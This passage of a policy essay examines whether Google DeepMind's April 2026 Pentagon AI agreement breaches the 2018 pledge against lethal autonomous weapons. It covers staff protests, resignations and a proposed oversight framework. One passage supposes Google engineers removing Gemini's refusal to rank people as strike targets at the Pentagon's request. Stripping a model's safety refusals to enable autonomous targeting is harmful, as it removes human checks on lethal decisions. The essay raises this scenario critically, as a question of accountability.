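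Hassabis still supports some outside rules. In a mid-2026 essay, he proposed a standards body within the US government to test the most capable models. Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would update its tests regularly, which would avoid the problem he sees in rules fixed years ahead.

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He told staff that handing over daily operations would give him time to "focus on the big picture". Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, now runs it and reports to Pichai. In a memo that Google published, Hassabis called the unit "the AI engine room of Google". He may now have more influence over Alphabet's general direction,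 but he no longer manages the people who build Gemini.

### Google's public defence

Hassabis thinks autonomous weapons shouldn't exist, and nothing he has said about them is as permissive as Google's April 2026 statement, in which the company opposed them only "without appropriate human oversight". Google's wording resembles the Pentagon's policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

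Google also said that providing API access to its commercial models on "industry-standard" terms was a responsible approach to national security. Turner considers the mention of an API misleading because it suggests the usual arrangement, in which requests go to the supplier, who can check them for misuse. Turner guesses that Google instead installs servers inside the Pentagon's closed network. Other AI companies did sign agreements similar to Google's, as Fortune (2026) noted, but most of them never signed the 2018 pledge.

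### Legg and Suleyman

None of the three founders appears to have commented publicly on the 2018 pledge since Google signed the April 2026 agreement. Legg doesn't appear to have made any substantial public statement on military AI since 2018. In July 2026 he was still Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, and his name is still on the pledge. He may agree with Hassabis, or he may have objected in private.

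Suleyman has had less to do with Google's decisions. He moved from DeepMind to a policy and product job at Google at the end of 2019, left in early 2022 and co-founded Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi. In March 2024 he joined Microsoft to run its consumer AI division. Hassabis told Mallaby that "maybe for Mustafa, too" the failed talks with Google had been a matter of growing up, but that is Hassabis's account of Suleyman's views.

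Suleyman's writing is closer to the 2015 letter. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he warned that AI and cheap drones would give small groups great destructive power, and argued that societies must find ways to contain such technologies. The book is mainly about the spread of dangerous tools and doesn't settle what a company should sell to its own government.

Microsoft sells a great deal to the US military. In 2021 it won an Army contract worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, which the defence company Anduril took over in 2025. It shares the Pentagon's joint cloud contract with Google, and it was among the eight companies in the War Department's May 2026 announcement on classified AI. Unlike Google, it also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. These decisions fall largely outside the consumer division Suleyman was hired to run, so they are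 weak evidence of his own views.

On 4 April 2025 Ibtihal Aboussad, a Microsoft engineer, interrupted Suleyman's speech at the company's fiftieth-anniversary event and accused Microsoft of selling AI weapons to the Israeli military. He thanked her for her protest, said "I hear you", and continued his speech.

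## Whether Google's agreements break the pledge

Google DeepMind's own staff have pressed this question hardest. They began objecting to military contracts before Google dropped its ban on weapons, and many object to more than the pledge forbids.

### Letters, a union drive and resignations

In a letter dated 16 May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind workers, about 5% of its staff, asked its leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, to end military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and to set up a body that would prevent such use in future. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, responded at a staff meeting in June. According to notes seen by TIME, she said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service legally bound its cloud customers. TIME's *Workers at Google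 DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts* reported that, three months after the letter, Google had met none of the workers' requests.

Some staff began pushing for a union in February 2025, when Google dropped its ban on weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a WIRED report. A year later, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, Turner wrote a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, to do everything in his power to stop any deal that broke similar limits. About 250 colleagues signed it. In late April more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified AI work, but Google still signed the April 2026 agreement.

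A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May. That is well below the 3,100 signatures on the 2018 letter against Project Maven, but the comparison may understate the opposition. The researcher said many staff didn't know about the agreement because Google had never clearly told them. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists, which made organising harder.

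In May members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition for their union and another, Unite. Nolan (2026) noted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the wider staff had not voted, so the 98% gives little indication of how many of the roughly 1,000 eligible workers agreed. The members want Google to restore its ban on weapons, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

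Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily on 19 May but agreed to talks through ACAS, a public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The talks didn't produce an agreement. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny. The ballot had not yet taken place on 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that it would cover 1,200 staff.

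Even if staff win union recognition, they might not get a say over contracts. Statutory recognition in Britain ordinarily covers only pay, hours and holiday. Google DeepMind mentioned the same three subjects in its statement declining the request, which was carried by Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. Employees told Steinhorn that management now argues they can't bargain over which projects they work on.

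Some people left instead. Turner's last day was 9 June 2026. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, resigned in October. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control how the Pentagon used its AI and little insight into that use. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces much of the BBC's report.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who worked on running electricity grids more efficiently, stopped work the day after the April 2026 agreement became public. She used up her sick leave and holiday, then formally resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports her explanation that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people. According to Steinhorn, she was also worried about the lack of human oversight in automated killing,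 which is closer to the pledge's concern. But her main objection is to military work as such, and it would stand even if an officer carefully approved every strike. The pledge accepts some military uses of AI, so Liguori could have good reason to leave even if Google kept it.

Liguori spoke out despite a contract that barred her for life from criticising Google. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported in November that a Google executive had told UK staff the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Current employees told the BBC they were afraid to speak, so their public silence is weak evidence that they approve.

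### Turner's proposal and Jeff Dean

Turner thought Google could ignore a hundred resignations by ordinary researchers but not the loss of Dean. He also thought Dean had already promised to resign by signing the 2018 pledge. Dean had posted publicly against using AI for lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner had asked him to sign it, and credits him as the only Google executive to act in public.

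Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March. Turner hoped Dean would threaten to resign if Google accepted "any lawful use" terms, and brought a 25-page proposal for what Google could offer the Pentagon instead. Turner later published a general version as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*.

The proposal sets two limits. The first bars the company's AI from any system that selects and attacks targets, unless an identifiable person forms an independent judgement about each attack. It applies even when the AI is only part of a targeting system, but exempts automatic defences against incoming weapons. The second bars using bulk data to profile people who aren't already specific subjects of investigation.

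A review body of seven senior staff would check contracts against these limits. It couldn't block a contract, but an annual report to AI staff would include how often the chief executive overrode its findings. In the published version, any use that came near either limit would have to run in a cloud where the company could monitor and suspend it. On networks cut off from the company, the customer would get only models with general targeting and profiling abilities removed.

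Dean didn't take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. The senior staff had not answered by the time Google signed.

Outsiders can't check most of this, so Turner tells readers to discount his descriptions of private conversations. But the New York Times reported on the petition, and Dean's signature on the brief is public. Turner's guess that Dean never threatened to quit has much less support. He infers it from the lack of binding limits in the agreement, but Dean could have made the threat and still failed to get them. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, but says Google could then have turned down the deal.

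### Turner's argument

Turner argues that Google is trying to build the best AI in the world and supply it to a military that wants AI in lethal autonomous weapons. Google has also given up its ability to restrict how that military uses it. Turner concludes that someone who signed the pledge, knows this and keeps building the AI is supporting such weapons, which they promised not to do.

He anticipates the reply that failing to prohibit something isn't the same as supporting it. He says the contract leaves a signer uncertain about how the Pentagon will use Gemini, but "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He also rejects the argument that signers should stay to steer Google from inside. The agreement was probably the clearest test the Gemini project will ever face, and in his view the signers' influence produced no binding limit.

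Turner sees three honest options for a signer: explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold to it and why, or quit. He adds that signers who stay and keep quiet show everyone who negotiates with them that they break promises under pressure, so others will trust their next promise less. Even a signer who did everything possible to stop the agreement would face this choice, because a pledge is supposed to hold when keeping it is hard.

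Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the 2025 revision of the AI Principles and the April 2026 agreement "appear to violate" the pledge. The revision is the weaker example, because deleting a promise not to build weapons removes a barrier to building them but doesn't itself help anyone build them.

Whether the Pentagon wants fully autonomous weapons is also open to dispute. Its officials said during the quarrel with Anthropic that they didn't want them. But Turner says the department's 2026 budget request sought more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marine Corps, and the drone-swarm contest also suggests strong interest. However, "autonomous weapons" in a budget can include systems that wait for human approval before they fire.

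### Whether a general-purpose model counts as support

"Support" can reasonably be read as help that makes a real difference to a lethal autonomous weapon, given by someone who knows or should know where it is going. If the word covered anything useful supplied to an army with an autonomous weapons programme, no signatory could sell that army email without breaking the pledge, and the pledge's concession that some military uses of AI are acceptable would mean very little.

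Ordinary office use of Gemini falls well outside the pledge. Google's best defence is that the classified agreement does too, because it supplies the same general model that other customers get. Google also withdrew from a project that called for a purpose-built system to control drones. There is no public evidence that Gemini runs an autonomous weapon.

Two of the reported terms make this defence harder to sustain. The clause on autonomous weapons mentions target selection, so the parties evidently foresaw that someone might use Gemini for it. Google must also help adjust the model's safety settings when the government asks. If Gemini refused to rank people for an autonomous strike and Google engineers removed the refusal at the Pentagon's request, they would have done specific work to make the weapon function. It would be hard to call that the sale of a general-purpose product. Nobody has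 reported such a request.

The lack of evidence that Gemini runs an autonomous weapon means little, because the networks are secret and Google reportedly can't see what happens on them. Whether Google has broken the pledge therefore depends largely on when a promise not to support something counts as broken. A man who promises never to fund his brother's gambling and then gives him a signed blank cheque hasn't yet paid for a bet. But he has given up control over whether he keeps the promise, and it would be odd for him to claim he is keeping it because he hasn't heard of any bets.

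On a strict reading of the pledge, Google DeepMind supports a lethal autonomous weapon only once its model contributes to one, and nobody outside the classified networks can show that this has happened. On Turner's reading, supplying the model without an enforceable limit already counts as support. Turner's reading fits the pledge's purpose better, because the signatories made it knowing that no law would restrain anyone else. The strict reading is still a fair defence against the accusation that Google DeepMind has already helped to build such a weapon.

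### "Appropriate human oversight" and "without human intervention"

The pledge condemns weapons that select and attack targets "without human intervention", and its first argument is that nobody should delegate a decision to kill to a machine. The reported clause in Google's agreement applies to autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". This implies that an autonomous weapon with appropriate oversight would be acceptable, but the pledge has no category for such weapons.

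The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon much as the pledge does, as one that can select and attack targets after activation without further action by an operator. But the directive allows these weapons under certain conditions. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate" human judgement. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, although the directive exempts some defensive systems and allows waivers in urgent cases.

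The directive does not require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where to release a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target, then leave the weapon to find the individual targets. The Pentagon could therefore use a weapon covered by the pledge and still comply fully with its own directive.

*On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* quotes the equivalent clause in OpenAI's contract, which says the Pentagon will not use the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons". That is firmer than "should not", but the clause applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so it can't be stricter than those rules.

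Google could reply that its clause includes the word "control" as well as "oversight", and that the only appropriate control over a machine that kills people is a person's approval of each attack. The parties may have agreed on that privately. Turner's proposal also uses the word "appropriate", but Turner spends several paragraphs defining it, while press reports mention no definition in Google's agreement. Without one, the Pentagon's established definition is the most likely guide to the word's meaning, and it is looser than the pledge.

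### One case, three kinds of approval

Suppose Gemini, running on a classified network, reads surveillance reports and ranks 60 people as targets for armed drones. An officer has an hour to deal with the list.

| What the officer does | The 2018 pledge | The reported contract clause |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each person separately | Does not forbid it | Allows it, if the officer's control is "appropriate" |
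| Approves all 60 at once | Depends on what the officer knows and decides | Allows it, if the Pentagon considers this "appropriate" |
| Approves nobody and lets the drones attack | Forbids it | Says "should not", unless another form of oversight is "appropriate" |

With separate approvals, the officer has a minute for each person and makes every decision, so Google would be helping to kill people without breaking the pledge. If the list grew to 600, the officer would have six seconds for each person. That would just satisfy the "five-second rule" that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed to Congress. Axios quotes the group's warning that an operator without a few seconds to think can become "a rubber-stamping function". Turner's proposal would probably rule out the arrangement anyway, because it excludes systems that produce recommendations too fast, or produce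 too many, for anyone to judge them properly. A person would still be in the loop by FLI's definition, but the argument against delegating decisions to kill would apply almost as strongly as if there were no officer.

The reported clause doesn't distinguish between two ways of approving a batch of targets. In the first, an officer reads 60 files and signs one order, having decided about each person. In the second, an officer authorises strikes on "the 60 highest-ranked people" while the software keeps updating the ranking, so the officer doesn't know whom the drones will attack. Because the machine selects the targets after the officer's decision, the system in the second case is a lethal autonomous weapon even though a human approved the strikes.

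If the drones attack without the officer approving any target, the pledge forbids the system, and Google DeepMind would be supporting it by supplying the model that picks the targets. The contract is less clear, because an officer who watches the drones on a screen and can call them back might count as providing appropriate oversight. Even if nobody watches, the clause is worded only as something the Pentagon "should not" do. Lawfare, which covers national security law, points out that outsiders can't tell whether the AI companies' red lines are enforceable without knowing what type of contract they are in. Google would also have to learn about the drones before it could complain.

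### Whom the pledge binds

Google didn't sign the pledge, so Google can't break it. Google's best reply to the complaint is that it made the agreement and its cloud business sells the product, while DeepMind only does research and builds models. One DeepMind employee told TIME in 2024 that military contracts were no longer really DeepMind's decision.

But the pledge covers support as well as sales. Google DeepMind builds the model, and its engineers may have to adjust the safety settings, so it can support a weapon without signing a contract with the customer. If Google DeepMind is bound by the pledge, it is not excused because another part of Google made the deal.

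It is less certain whether Google DeepMind is bound by the pledge, which has no rule about successors. But public promises would mean very little if a company could escape them by merging with its owner's other laboratory. Google DeepMind hasn't publicly disowned the signature. Ibrahim's assurance to staff, a year after the merger, suggests that the merged unit's leaders thought they had a commitment on weapons, although she may have been referring only to Google's own ban, which was then in force. Her assurance was narrower than the pledge in one way, since it covered designing and deploying AI but not supporting others who did.

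The individual signers have no such excuse, because a person's promise still holds after a change of employer or job title. Not every signer at Google has to resign, though, since someone who studies protein structures there contributes almost nothing to what the Pentagon does with Gemini. Dean, who was co-leading Gemini when Google signed, contributes a great deal, and so did Hassabis, who was running the unit. Each could reply that leaving would change nothing because others would quickly take over the work. That is a reason to doubt that resigning would help, but they promised not to take part, whatever others might do. If the April 2026 agreement does amount to support, Dean and Hassabis are the signers most clearly in breach of the pledge.

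It is harder to judge whether Legg has broken the pledge, because little is public about how his work as chief AGI scientist contributes to Gemini. Suleyman left Google before Gemini existed, so Google's agreement can't put him in breach. The pledge still applies to him at Microsoft, but Microsoft's military contracts are mostly outside the division he was hired to run.
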